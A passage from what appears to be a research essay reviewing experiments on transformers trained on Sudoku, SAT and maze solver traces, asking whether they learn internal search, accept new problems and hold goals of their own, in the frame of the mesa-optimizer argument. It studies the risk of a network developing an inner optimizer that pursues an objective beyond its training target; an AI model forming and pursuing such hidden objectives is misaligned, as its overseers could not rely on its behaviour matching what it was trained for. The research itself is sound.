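| Decision trees | about 18% of formulas | about 1.3% |

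The internal errors are less serious than they look, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If the errors were independent, the error rates per neuron would be about 1.1% and 0.6%. Still, the description that better predicts the verdict is less accurate about the neurons, so matching the output well is not enough to confirm a mechanism.

The "or" is also an idealisation. To reproduce the verdicts, the researchers had to set active neurons to a higher value than they often reach in the real network. Without this adjustment, 13% to 25% of the verdicts changed, so the real network probably often adds up moderate signals from several neurons.

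Even with these reservations, the network comes close to the parallel check of all assignments that would count as internal search. This is evidence that gradient descent can find such a procedure, as premise 4 requires. But the network had no solver to imitate, so the result is not evidence that imitating traces produces one. A network that writes out its steps may be less likely to check alternatives internally, since it can leave them to later passes. The method is also suited only to small formulas. Fast algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but the network could use brute force at this size.

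### Guesses and backtracking

Kniazev and Fijalkow's traces contained hidden singles, guesses and failed branches, but their circuit explains only naked singles. Finding a hidden single instead requires counting the cells in a unit that can still take a given digit. The solver always writes every available naked single before it looks for a hidden one, and the network may reproduce this order through the large boost from the detectors.

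The researchers searched for neurons that respond when a cell has exactly one candidate. A similar scan could look for signs of backtracking, such as neurons that detect contradictions by responding when an empty cell has no candidates. Probes could also test whether the digits from a failed branch disappear from the network's representation after the marker that ends the branch.

Part of the guessing mechanism in Giannoulis and colleagues' network is built into its design. When the network is about to guess, a program adds 81 tokens, one for each cell, and the network is trained to predict each cell's correct digit at its token. These tokens can attend to one another, and the network bases its guess on them. It therefore attempts the whole solution in one pass before committing to a digit. This could involve some internal search, or only learned estimates of which digits are likely.

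HRM shows a different kind of guessing. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its answers as it repeatedly ran the same layers. On individual hard puzzles, the error often stayed level for many rounds and then fell to zero almost at once. In other cases, the activations settled on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu interpret these wrong answers as states in which small changes no longer reduce the number of conflicts.

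Rodrigues and Kang describe the same model as gradually refining a solution. The two accounts may differ partly because the studies looked at the data differently, since Ren and Liu also found smooth progress when they averaged over many puzzles. Neither study found that the model records a guess, tests it and returns to the state before the guess.

Although HRM solved 55% of a set of extremely hard puzzles, it also failed on some puzzles with only one empty cell. Applying the rule for naked singles would have filled that cell. Training the model on easier versions of its training puzzles as well removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard set to 59.9%. The original model had evidently learned a method that depended on the difficulty of its training puzzles.

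The most detailed account of backtracking comes from a different problem, graph search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies a two-layer transformer that uses depth-first search to look for a path through a graph. One attention head gives a high score to every unvisited neighbour that the search can move to. Another gives a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. The model therefore backtracks only when no unvisited neighbour is left.

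The second head finds the way back by combining the recorded moves into and out of the current node. The departure and return of each completed visit to a neighbour cancel out, leaving only the original arrival. The researchers fixed the first layer and some of the second by hand and trained the rest on relabelled copies of one small graph. They proved that the trained network generalises to every graph with the same number of nodes. This shows that gradient descent can learn which takes priority, moving on or going back, but not that it would find the whole mechanism unaided.

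Ma and Sojoudi also proved that more layers can let a transformer look ahead. With k layers and attention in both directions, a suitable transformer can check whether the target is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 33 steps for eight layers. They built these deeper networks by hand and did not train them.

A graph search backtracks when it has no new move from its current node, but a Sudoku solver has to backtrack as soon as one cell has no candidates, even if other cells still have forced moves. Backtracking only when no other move is available would not be enough, because the contradiction has to override those moves. In SAT, Phua and colleagues found that a network's decision to continue or backtrack can also depend on the recorded path, so a circuit for backtracking may use more than the current constraints.

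## Whether decisions follow the state or the recorded path

In most formats, the solver trace grows during the search, so a network choosing its next step has access to both the current state and everything that led to it. The decision to continue or backtrack should depend only on the state, so two paths to the same state should lead to the same decision.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) and (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). One solver guesses a = true and then b = true, while another makes the same guesses in the opposite order. Both reach the same state, where one clause requires c to be true and the other requires it to be false. Both must therefore backtrack, and the order of their guesses affects only which guess they undo. A network might instead have learned to backtrack right after a guess about b, because that is where contradictions usually appeared in its training traces. It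 would then backtrack on the first path but continue on the second.

Trace imitation does not rule out such a habit. Phua and colleagues express the value of the earlier record as

L*(S) − L*(S, H) = I(Y; H | S)

Y is the decision, S is the state as written in the trace, and H is the record of earlier steps. L* is the lowest loss any predictor can reach with the information in brackets, and I is the information that H adds about Y once S is known. If the state determines the decision, the right-hand side is zero and a perfect predictor gains nothing from the record. But a network trained on a limited number of traces can still reach a fairly low loss with a rule that uses the record, because the record and the state usually indicate the same decision in those traces.

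### The same state with different histories

Phua and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 traces of 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and 200 clauses. After each step, an outside program does the unit propagation and writes the resulting state into a new block of text, and the network then either guesses or backtracks. The latest block contains all the information required for that decision. Simple hand-written rules solve all of the formulas with the help of the same program, so the formulas are not hard.

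To test whether decisions depend on the path, the researchers paired moments from different searches. Both moments in a pair had the same current block, the same number of open guesses, and the same presence or absence of a contradiction, but different earlier steps. The ordinary network's preferred action was the same in only 71% of 28,420 pairs. In graph coloring, where neighboring nodes must have different colors, the preferred actions matched in 89% of 458 pairs.

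The researchers then trained the same network with a different attention mask, the rule that determines which tokens the network can use when processing each token. Under this mask, the network can use the problem and the current step's block, but no earlier blocks. The traces, loss and number of parameters stayed the same. The masked network chose the same action in every pair. The design guarantees this, because position numbering restarts in each block, so the input available at the current step is identical in both cases.

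The 71% figure covers the whole action, including which variable to guess, and two different guesses can both be sensible. To isolate the decision to backtrack, Phua and colleagues took 1,314 states, 113 of which contained a contradiction, and measured how often each network gave a higher probability of backtracking to a state with a contradiction than to one without. By this measure, the ordinary network recognised contradictions slightly better than the masked network when both had the record (94% against 90%) and clearly worse when neither did (77% against 90%).

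The difference is much larger in complete searches. The table shows the share of 200 formulas each network solved, averaged over several training runs.

| Network and training data | Tested with the full record | Tested with the current state only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 full traces | 16.5% | 4.8% |
| Earlier steps masked, 5,000 full traces | 28.9% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary attention, 5,000 single states | – | 69.3% |
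| Ordinary attention, 100,000 single states | – | 93.0% |
| Small non-transformer network, 100,000 single states | – | 99.2% |

The 5,000 full traces contain about 150,000 decisions, so the masked network is most fairly compared with the network trained on 100,000 single states. The mask hides the content of the full record, so that content cannot explain the masked network's low score when the record is present. Phua and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing text, which pushes later blocks to positions that the network did not encounter in training. In nearly all of these failures, the search ran out of tokens.

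It may seem odd that the masked network could solve 93.4% of the formulas, since it gave backtracking less than an even chance in about half of the states with a contradiction. The two kinds of error have very different costs, however. A missed dead end only delays the search, whereas backtracking from a state that can still be completed may remove the solution for good. If a path to a solution has M decision points and the network wrongly backtracks at each with probability α, the path survives with probability

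(1 − α)^M

With α = 0.1 and M = 20, this is 12%. Formulas often have more than one path to a solution, so actual searches do better. Phua and colleagues simulated the errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect detector of dead ends. The search solved about 89% of the formulas when the detector wrongly rejected 10% of the good states, 56% when it rejected 20%, and none when it rejected 50%. When the detector instead missed half of the dead ends, the search still solved every formula.

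### One objective, several procedures

The ordinary and masked networks learned different procedures from the same traces with the same loss. When trained on single states instead, the ordinary transformer learned a decision rule based on the state. This is a problem for premise 3, because the objective of predicting the solver's next step did not determine which procedure the network learned. The small non-transformer network showed that the rule for reacting to a contradiction was general and easy to learn, yet gradient descent did not produce it when the record contained other cues.

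Hiding each earlier block with a probability of one half during training was not enough to make the network work from the current state alone. It solved only 3.8% of the formulas that way. The researchers also tried penalising the network for reacting differently to different histories, but it lowered the penalty by favouring "continue" at every contradiction.

Masking the record helps only if the current block describes the state. In a variant whose blocks listed the open variables but not the results of propagation, the masked network solved 4.7% of the formulas and the ordinary one 18.2%, with the full record available at test time. This limitation applies to Sudoku networks such as Kniazev and Fijalkow's, which has to use the record of placements to determine what is on the board. Presenting the same digits in a different order could still test whether that network depends on the path.

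The choice of training data had a similar effect in an earlier study of navigation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict taxi routes through Manhattan turn by turn. They tested whether the networks allowed the same continuations for two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect score was 1. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50, although nearly all the turns both networks predicted were legal.

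The low score had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random detours, the network trained on shortest routes went from producing valid routes 99% of the time to 69%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were detours. This second network was also larger and had far more training data, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference. In the board game Othello, a network trained on synthetic games passed the same kind of test, while one trained on championship games mostly failed.

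### How much the SAT comparison can support

The fall from 16.5% to 4.8% is the weakest part of the evidence, because the unfamiliar input format may explain it. The ordinary network was trained only on problems followed by the complete record, but the test gave it a state from the middle of a search with nothing before it. The masked network's training resembled the test, because its mask hides the record at every training step.

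The pairs with different histories avoid this objection because both members have the usual format, but they mix the choice of a guess with the decision to backtrack. In a further test with 30 variables, a program chose the variables and the network only had to decide whether to continue. The masked network was right every time and the ordinary one 68% of the time on average, though the ordinary network's results varied widely between training runs. The evidence that decisions depend on the path is therefore good, but the effect on backtracking alone is less certain than the 71% figure suggests.

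The path also affected the guesses. When a perfect detector of dead ends decided when to backtrack, the masked network solved every formula with the full record. The ordinary network solved 46% on average, again with wide variation. Dependence on the path is not always a fault in guessing, because a solver may reasonably use earlier failures to choose its next guess. However, the low solve rate suggests that the ordinary network was not using earlier failures well.

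Scale is another limitation. A network with 6 million parameters trained on 5,000 traces may learn accidental patterns that a larger one trained on more data would not. But scale alone may not be enough, since Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and 91 million training sequences and still scored only 0.50.

The experiment also leaves out propagation and recognizing a dead end before a contradiction is visible, both of which matter for internal search. Phua and colleagues tried to train separate classifiers to foresee dead ends. The classifiers never intervened at the default settings, and when adjusted to intervene more often, they removed branches that led to solutions. One likely reason is that the solver's traces rarely contain the states that a network reaches in its own searches.

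Foreseeing dead ends would have made many more formulas solvable within the limits. About half were solvable in one set of searches that backtracked only after a visible contradiction, and all were solvable when a perfect detector looked ahead. A network that could foresee dead ends in its activations would be much stronger evidence for premise 4 than one that reacts correctly to a contradiction in the text.

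### Mazes solved after irrelevant traces

A network can also depend too little on the recorded path. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on search traces unrelated to the problem, and the networks still found the answer.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, an algorithm that keeps a list of the cells it has discovered and repeatedly expands the most promising one. It ranks each cell n by

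f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to its list or expands, along with both numbers. After the trace comes the path.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One learned from the paths alone and another from correct search traces followed by paths. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze had a different maze's trace but its own correct path. The training mazes had no loops. The table shows how many of 1,000 test mazes of each type the transformers solved with a legal path.

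| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops, with long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Cave-like, with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given. Its advantage was even larger when the training mazes could contain loops. It then solved 89.1% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 56.2% for the network trained on correct traces. A second training run gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

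These networks must have computed the path without relying on the content of the written search. In training, the swapped trace was independent of the maze, so a network that imitated it well would write nothing useful about the current maze. The network could have computed the path in its activations while writing the irrelevant trace or while writing the path itself. Either way, the result is evidence that a network can do substantial computation without writing it down.

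This does not show that the work was a search. A maze without loops has only one direct route between two cells, and filling in dead ends until only that route is left will find it. This method applies a local rule repeatedly and never compares alternatives. The mazes with loops are harder, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not require the shortest path, and a legal path may be much easier to find.

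It is less clear why irrelevant traces help at all. The extra tokens may give the network more forward passes before it answers. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) contrasts this explanation with the view that written steps help because of the facts and intermediate values they contain, and reports evidence that this content matters. Alternatively, predicting A*'s moves may teach the network something general about grids, even when the moves come from another maze.

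Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise the consistency of the training traces. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, they varied the share of swapped traces. Accuracy fell at first but recovered when nearly all the traces were swapped. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the maze experiments and suggests that a regular pattern may matter more for training a network than meaningful steps. Another possible explanation is that mixed data makes the task harder, because the network can't predict whether the next trace should match the maze.

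Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, improved the networks' answers but not their traces. The network trained on swapped traces went from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy on its own type of maze and still wrote no valid traces. For the network trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

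One of Valmeekam and colleagues' own experiments is evidence against this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, on 50,000 mazes. On mazes with long corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% with swapped traces and 99.3% with correct ones. This suggests that the large gain from swapped traces depends on the difficulty of learning to solve mazes from scratch. The researchers note that the model may have already seen maze problems.

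### A partial replication in arithmetic

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a group that included two members of the maze team, repeated the swap with school-style word problems and found a clear limit. The problems come from a generator that records which quantities each answer depends on, so a program can check every written step. The researchers trained networks with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23.

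| Training text | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 87.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Correct traces, with the first tenth of the sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |

A program that always answered zero would get about 15%, so the networks with swapped traces had almost no ability to solve the harder problems. Even on familiar ones they did slightly worse than the network that wrote no trace. They averaged 82%, but their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got longer. They solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. For longer calculations, much of a network's accuracy clearly depended on the content of the written steps.

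In the scrambled traces, the words and numbers at the beginning were in random order. None of these traces passed the check, yet accuracy did not suffer. Scrambling the first 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy on problems with 20 operations to 43.5%, still far above the 18.0% without a trace. Written steps can therefore be useful without forming a valid derivation, as long as enough of them concern the problem.

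The network trained on correct traces also produced invalid ones. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the network may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace was invalid.

The results for the word problems and the mazes may differ because the tasks are structured differently. In the word problems, each quantity can depend on the one before, so larger problems need more sequential steps, eventually more than fit into one forward pass. Many parts of a maze can be processed in parallel, and the network writes the path over many passes instead of giving a single number. Solving SAT by DPLL is more like the word problems because it involves long chains of dependent deductions, so the swapped-maze result is a poor guide to whether a SAT network could do without its written search.

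Two other studies from 2026 argue against treating written steps as mere decoration. One of them, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, responds to *Beyond Semantics*, which found that the length of maze traces followed difficulty for familiar mazes but not for unfamiliar ones. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that trace length in large reasoning models follows fine details of arithmetic problems, such as the effect of carrying a digit, much as human effort does. This limits how loosely the traces can be connected to the problem, but it doesn't establish that they describe the computation.

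*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tested whether language models' moves in a game depend on their written reasoning by deleting parts of that reasoning and letting the models choose again. Some deletions changed the chosen move, so the text affected the decision. Deleting the passages about positions many moves ahead made hardly any difference, even though those passages most resemble search.

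## Whether the learned procedure accepts new problems and has a goal

A network that searches well could still be harmless if it handled only one kind of problem and had no aim beyond predicting the next token. Premise 5 is that the learned procedure accepts new problems and goals, and premise 6 is that it serves an objective the model itself holds.

### Rules in the weights and rules in the prompt

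The Sudoku networks receive only the clues, not the rules, such as the rule that a row can't contain two 7s. The rules are the same in every training puzzle, so a network can store them in its weights. But because the input doesn't include the rules, the network has to be retrained if one changes.

A SAT network receives its constraints in the prompt. Each clause rules out some combinations of values, and every formula is a different list of clauses. Pan and colleagues almost certainly tested their networks only on new formulas, so the weights had to contain a way of applying whatever constraints the prompt listed. In a comment on Wentworth's post about general-purpose search, Thane Ruthenis argued that problems too unfamiliar for memorised answers create direct pressure towards generality. SAT training creates this pressure for handling constraints, because they change with each formula,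 whereas in Sudoku only the clues change.

SAT is also the better candidate because it is NP-complete, which means that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can be translated into a formula of manageable size. A network that solved every formula would therefore accept a very broad range of problems and return solutions, as Wentworth's definition requires.

Such a network already accepts new goals in a narrow sense, because the clauses define what counts as success and can be changed. Suppose someone wants to satisfy a six-variable formula with at most two variables true. At least one variable in every set of three must then be false, which takes 20 extra clauses of the form (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c). They could find the smallest possible number of true variables by lowering the limit until the network answers "unsatisfiable". That goal would still be the person's, since the network would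 only be answering a series of yes-or-no questions. The extra clauses would also nearly double the length of the formula, since Pan and colleagues' six-variable formulas have about 25 clauses.

A general training method does not guarantee a network that can accept new problems. Giannoulis and colleagues provide a program that can generate traces for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, once a user supplies the problem's rules. A network trained on those traces may still store the rules in its weights, as their Sudoku network does.

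### Giving Sudoku to a SAT network

Because SAT is NP-complete, Sudoku puzzles can be translated into SAT formulas. Researchers could therefore test premise 5 directly by giving translated puzzles to a network trained only on random SAT. If the network solved them, its procedure would work on a kind of problem absent from its training. Nobody appears to have run this test on a network trained on solver traces.

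*G-RRM* (2026), which uses recurrent networks to guide conventional solvers, describes the usual translation. An N × N puzzle needs N³ variables, one for each combination of cell and digit. Every cell must hold exactly one digit, and every row, column and box must hold each digit exactly once. This gives 4N² groups of N variables, and exactly one variable in each group must be true. One clause of N literals requires at least one to be true, and a two-literal clause for each pair prevents both from being true. The total number of clauses is

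4N² × (1 + N(N − 1)/2)

The resulting formulas are much larger than those the trained networks have handled:

| Problem | Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Sudoku, without clues | 729 | 11,988 | 16.4 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, without clues | 64 | 448 | 7 |
| Random 3-SAT, tests of networks that write full traces | 4 to 20 | 17 to 88 | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| 1-in-3 SAT | 25 | 15 | 0.6 |
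| Random 3-SAT, with unit propagation by an outside program | 50 | 200 | 4 |

Pan and colleagues trained the 3-SAT networks that write full traces, using formulas with at most 15 variables. Every clause in those formulas has exactly three literals, but the clauses from a 4×4 Sudoku have two or four. One can split a four-literal clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) into (a ∨ b ∨ x) and (¬x ∨ c ∨ d), but each split adds a variable. Splitting the 64 four-literal clauses of a 4×4 grid would bring the total to 128 variables, and a 9×9 grid would need 2,673.

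Clues make a Sudoku puzzle's formula smaller. If the bottom two rows of a 4×4 grid are full and the top two are empty, each of the eight empty cells has two candidates. That leaves 16 variables, which is within the range that Pan and colleagues tested. But every remaining clause has two literals, and fast methods exist for solving such formulas. This puzzle would therefore test whether the network accepts an unfamiliar kind of formula, but would barely test whether it can search.

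The other trained networks have different limitations. Phua and colleagues' system can handle 50 variables, but an outside program does the unit propagation, which includes naked and hidden singles. That program would do nearly all the solving on most Sudokus.

Giannoulis and colleagues use 1-in-3 SAT, which suits Sudoku better because each clause already requires exactly one literal to be true. Two clauses, (a, b, x) and (¬x, c, d), ensure that exactly one of a, b, c and d is true, where x is an extra variable. A 4×4 grid then takes 128 clauses instead of 448, but it also takes 128 variables, five times as many as their network was trained on.

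A fair test would therefore need a new network, trained on random formulas of about the right size with clauses of different lengths, and control formulas that match the Sudokus in size and clause length but have random contents. If the network solved the controls but failed on the Sudokus, it would be relying on features of random formulas. If it failed on both, the cause could be size, which already limits existing networks.

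Researchers could then change the rules without retraining the network. Requiring both diagonals of a 4×4 grid to contain every digit once adds only 56 clauses. A SAT network that solved this variant as reliably as it solves ordinary Sudoku would be accepting new rules, which the Sudoku networks cannot do.

### Precedents from graph networks

An older kind of network has passed a similar test. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained NeuroSAT on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The only training label was whether each formula was satisfiable. NeuroSAT keeps a vector for every literal and every clause, and updates these vectors by repeatedly passing messages between literals and the clauses that contain them.

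They then translated four kinds of graph problem into SAT, including graph coloring and finding a group of nodes that are all connected to each other. NeuroSAT received only the clauses. It found solutions for 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas, which had on average more than two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable random ones.

*DeepSAT* (2022) reports similar results for another graph-based network. After training on random formulas with 3 to 10 variables, the network solved 92% to 99% of small examples of the same four problems.

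NeuroSAT's success is also evidence for premise 4, because the network wrote no intermediate steps. Selsam and colleagues read the solutions from its activations. On a typical satisfiable formula, the network guessed "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds, then switched abruptly to a confident "satisfiable" as the solution appeared. Running it for four times as many rounds as in training raised the share of satisfiable 200-variable formulas it solved from under 10% to 25%.

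However, much of this generality comes from NeuroSAT's design. NeuroSAT applies the same weights to every literal and every clause, however many there are, and renaming the variables doesn't change its answer. A transformer has to learn both properties from its training data. NeuroSAT also ran for 512 rounds on the graph problems, compared with 26 in training, whereas one forward pass of an ordinary transformer can't run longer on a harder problem.

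What a network learns also depends on its training formulas. Selsam and colleagues trained the same design on formulas whose contradictions always came from one of three small sets of clauses. The new network classified every test formula correctly, but it seems to have done so by recognising those sets, and they found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable. *G4SATBench* (2023) similarly found that NeuroSAT generalised well after training on random formulas, but struggled on other problems after training on formulas from a single graph problem, such as finding connected groups. A network trained only on Sudokus written as SAT might learn the structure of Sudoku instead of a general method.

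### Altered rules and other puzzles

Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, tested how well a network handles altered rules. They used 6×6 grids in which every row and column contains each number from 1 to 6 once. Each puzzle also obeyed two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. Some were familiar, such as boxes or diagonals without repeats. Others linked two rows or columns. For example, one rule made each value in row 6 three higher than the value in the same column of row 1, starting again from 1 after 6.

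A small recurrent network with about 1.1 million parameters was trained on 500 combinations of rules, with 2,000 puzzles for each. One version received a symbolic description of the extra rules, another received two solved grids that obeyed them, and a third received no information about them. The table shows the share of puzzles each version solved completely.

| Test puzzles | No information | Description | Solved examples |
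|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combination of rules | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| New combination of familiar rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Familiar rules that never occurred together in training | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| New links between columns, after training with other column links | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| New links between columns, after training without any column links | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

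The 98.5% result shows that one network can take a new set of rules as input and apply it, at least when the individual rules are familiar. But this ability can be narrow. In the last row, the symbols for "link" and "column" had appeared separately in training but never in the same rule, and the network did worse with a correct description of the new rule than with no description.

Gangloff and Hůla suggest that a network which always receives a correct description never has to infer the rules from the grid, so it has no other way to get them when it misreads the description. Hiding the description in half of the training examples raised accuracy in the hardest test from 34.6% to 58.8%, which supports this explanation.

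SAT may avoid part of this problem because it has only one kind of rule, a clause that joins literals with "or". Pan and colleagues also renumbered the variables in training so that their networks would be trained on all the variable names. A new puzzle translated into SAT therefore combines familiar parts in new ways, without adding a new type of constraint. But this is an inference from two quite different experiments. Gangloff and Hůla trained their network on solved grids rather than solver traces, and did not test transformers.

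*ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) presents a benchmark suited to testing whether skill at one puzzle transfers to others. It covers Sudoku and three related puzzles, KenKen, Kakuro and Futoshiki. Futoshiki, for instance, has Sudoku's rules for rows and columns but replaces the boxes with "greater than" signs between some neighbouring cells. The benchmark defines complex solving strategies as combinations of simpler ones, so researchers can check whether a model has failed to learn the basic rules, to combine them or to transfer them.

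*PuzzleCraft* (2025) reports poor transfer between visual puzzles such as jigsaws. Its models, which take both images and text, improved at the puzzle they practised by reinforcement learning but not at the others, where they sometimes got worse. Models trained on a mixture of puzzles improved at all of them. But they could have learned each skill separately, so only a puzzle left out of the mixture would test premise 5.

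### Representing a goal, using it and pursuing it

A network that accepted any problem could still have no goal of its own. Evidence about goals is easy to overstate, because a network can represent a condition for success without using it to choose its moves. Even if the network does use the condition this way, it may not be pursuing it as a goal.

The solver writes "SAT" only when every clause contains a true literal. A network that reliably predicts this token on new formulas must therefore compute something close to that condition for success. The same information would help predict when a story about a solver ends.

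A network uses the condition if the condition affects which step it takes. Kniazev and Fijalkow's intervention is evidence of a limited form of this. When they made their network represent a digit as already present in a row, column and box, it stopped placing the digit there. The network therefore uses Sudoku's constraints to choose its moves. But the solver it imitates obeys the same constraints, so imitating it accurately also requires using them.

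A model pursues success if it chooses the step that leads to a solution even when the solver would choose a different one. Only this behavior would support premise 6. Ordinary solver traces seldom test for it, because the solver's deductions are also the best way to solve the puzzle. The main exception is when the solver guesses.

### Training on successful guesses

When a solver guesses wrongly, imitation training rewards the network for predicting that guess. Giannoulis and colleagues noticed this problem in their first method, which trained on full traces, including dead ends. They then removed the failed attempts and trained only on guesses that let simple rules complete the grid.

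They also changed the loss. A network that gives probability pᵢ to each guess i in the set S of successful guesses succeeds on a given attempt with probability P, the sum of pᵢ over S. If it starts afresh after each failure, the expected number of attempts is

1/P = 1 / (Σ pᵢ)

For numerical stability, they minimised the negative logarithm of this quantity, −log Σ pᵢ. Their earlier loss, −Σ log pᵢ, is low only if the network gives some probability to every successful guess. The new loss depends only on the total probability of the successful guesses, so the network can put most of its probability on the one it already rates most likely.

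The difference matters most when the network can't tell which guesses will work. Giannoulis and colleagues give an example, worked out here for ten possible guesses. Suppose a set of puzzles look alike to the network, guesses 1 to 9 all work in two-thirds of them, and only guess 10 works in the rest. Under the earlier loss, guess 10 gets a probability of 1/19 because the other nine appear more often among the correct answers, and the average number of attempts is about 7.0. Under −log Σ pᵢ, guess 10 gets a probability of 1/3 and the average falls to 2.

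The gain on real Sudokus was smaller. The network needed a median of 1.5 guesses with the new loss and 2.2 with the earlier one. The earlier loss was barely better than filling in correct digits at random, which needed 2.3.

Both networks in this comparison trained only on successful guesses, so the fall from 2.2 to 1.5 comes from the change in loss, not from removing the failures. Giannoulis and colleagues do not report how many guesses the network that imitated full traces made. The second method also solved slightly more puzzles, but both its search and its training data were different.

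The experiment still shows that the training target affects what a network does when it has to guess. A network trained to imitate a solver does best by matching the solver's probabilities. If the solver picks at random between two digits and only one is right, a perfect imitator will give each a probability of one half, even if it could compute which is right. Training on successes removes this reason to reproduce the solver's wrong guesses.

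Neither kind of training shows that the network has an objective of its own. In the success-only experiment, an outside program determined which guesses were successful and supplied them as the correct answers. The network may have learned that certain patterns of candidates usually go with a successful guess, and it could apply that rule without representing success. The procedure that restarts after a failure is also outside the network. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the network has a behavioral objective, since it behaves as if it were optimized to finish quickly, but the median of 1.5 doesn't show whether anything inside the network represents that aim.

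Changing the goal would be more informative. Researchers could train the network with a prompt token that specifies either a guess that completes the grid or one that quickly reaches a dead end. They could then request something new, such as a guess that completes the grid but avoids a certain box. If the network met this request without further training, it would have a procedure it could use for different goals. The goal would still come from the prompt, so this would be evidence for premise 5 but not for premise 6.

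### Containing an optimizer and being one

Even if a network trained on traces does search internally for solutions, it might use the results only for prediction. The network would then contain an optimizer but would not itself be an optimizer.

On the four-clause formula used earlier to illustrate DPLL, the solver first guesses a = true, which fails, and later finds a solution with a = false. Suppose a network works out this solution internally before it writes anything. If its only aim is to predict the solver, it will still write a = true. The search still helps it predict the backtracking marker a few tokens later, because the search has shown that the guess will fail. If its aim is to satisfy the formula, it will write a = false and skip the failed attempt.

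The 2022 essay *Simulators* by janus gives a general reason to expect the first behaviour. janus distinguishes a predictive model from the agents it simulates, and argues that the model can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the model's own. On this view, a network that can solve a formula immediately should easily simulate a solver that makes mistakes first.

In reply to a similar objection, one of the 2019 paper's authors said that a system that has learned optimization machinery can use it for any purpose. This is too strong for a small network trained on traces, because the result of an internal search can affect the output only through weights that training sets to improve prediction. However, further training can change those weights, so a network that merely contains an optimizer may need little more training to use it differently.

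Researchers could measure how short the step is by taking a network trained on full traces and continuing its training on a few hundred successful guesses. If it improved much faster than a similar network first trained on deductions alone, and the improvement extended to new puzzles, it had probably already learned to compute something about which guesses succeed. That would be evidence of a hidden ability, but it would not show that the original network had been trying to succeed, since the researchers would have supplied the new objective.

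This objection also doesn't rule out every inner optimizer. A network could search over possible next tokens for the one the solver is most likely to write. It would then meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, with prediction as its objective. Premise 6 is the stronger claim that the model uses its search for a goal beyond prediction.

### A solver with a systematic flaw

A decisive test of that claim needs traces in which the best prediction and the best move regularly differ. Researchers could produce them with a deliberately flawed solver.

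Suppose the solver doesn't check boxes when it fills a cell. In one puzzle, a cell's row and column leave 1 and 6 as candidates, but its box already contains a 1. A sound solver would write the 6, the only remaining candidate. The flawed solver tries the lower digit first, writes the 1, finds the repeated 1 at its next check, and backtracks to the 6. It still solves every puzzle, and its traces show both the mistake and the correction. A network that imitates the solver will write the 1, while one that pursues the solution will write the 6.

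The flaw has to be systematic. If the solver made random errors in 20% of such cases, the best predictor would give the right digit a probability of 80%. Always choosing the most probable token would then remove every error, and the network would outperform the solver without having a goal. With a systematic flaw, the wrong digit is the most probable token, so accurate prediction produces the wrong move.

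The flaw also has to be easy to detect. Ordinary traces already contain guesses that the clues rule out, but it can take many steps of reasoning to show that a guess is wrong, so a network that copies one may have failed to detect the error. Here, the network only needs to detect a 1 in the same box, and researchers could first train the same architecture on sound traces to confirm that it learns to do this.

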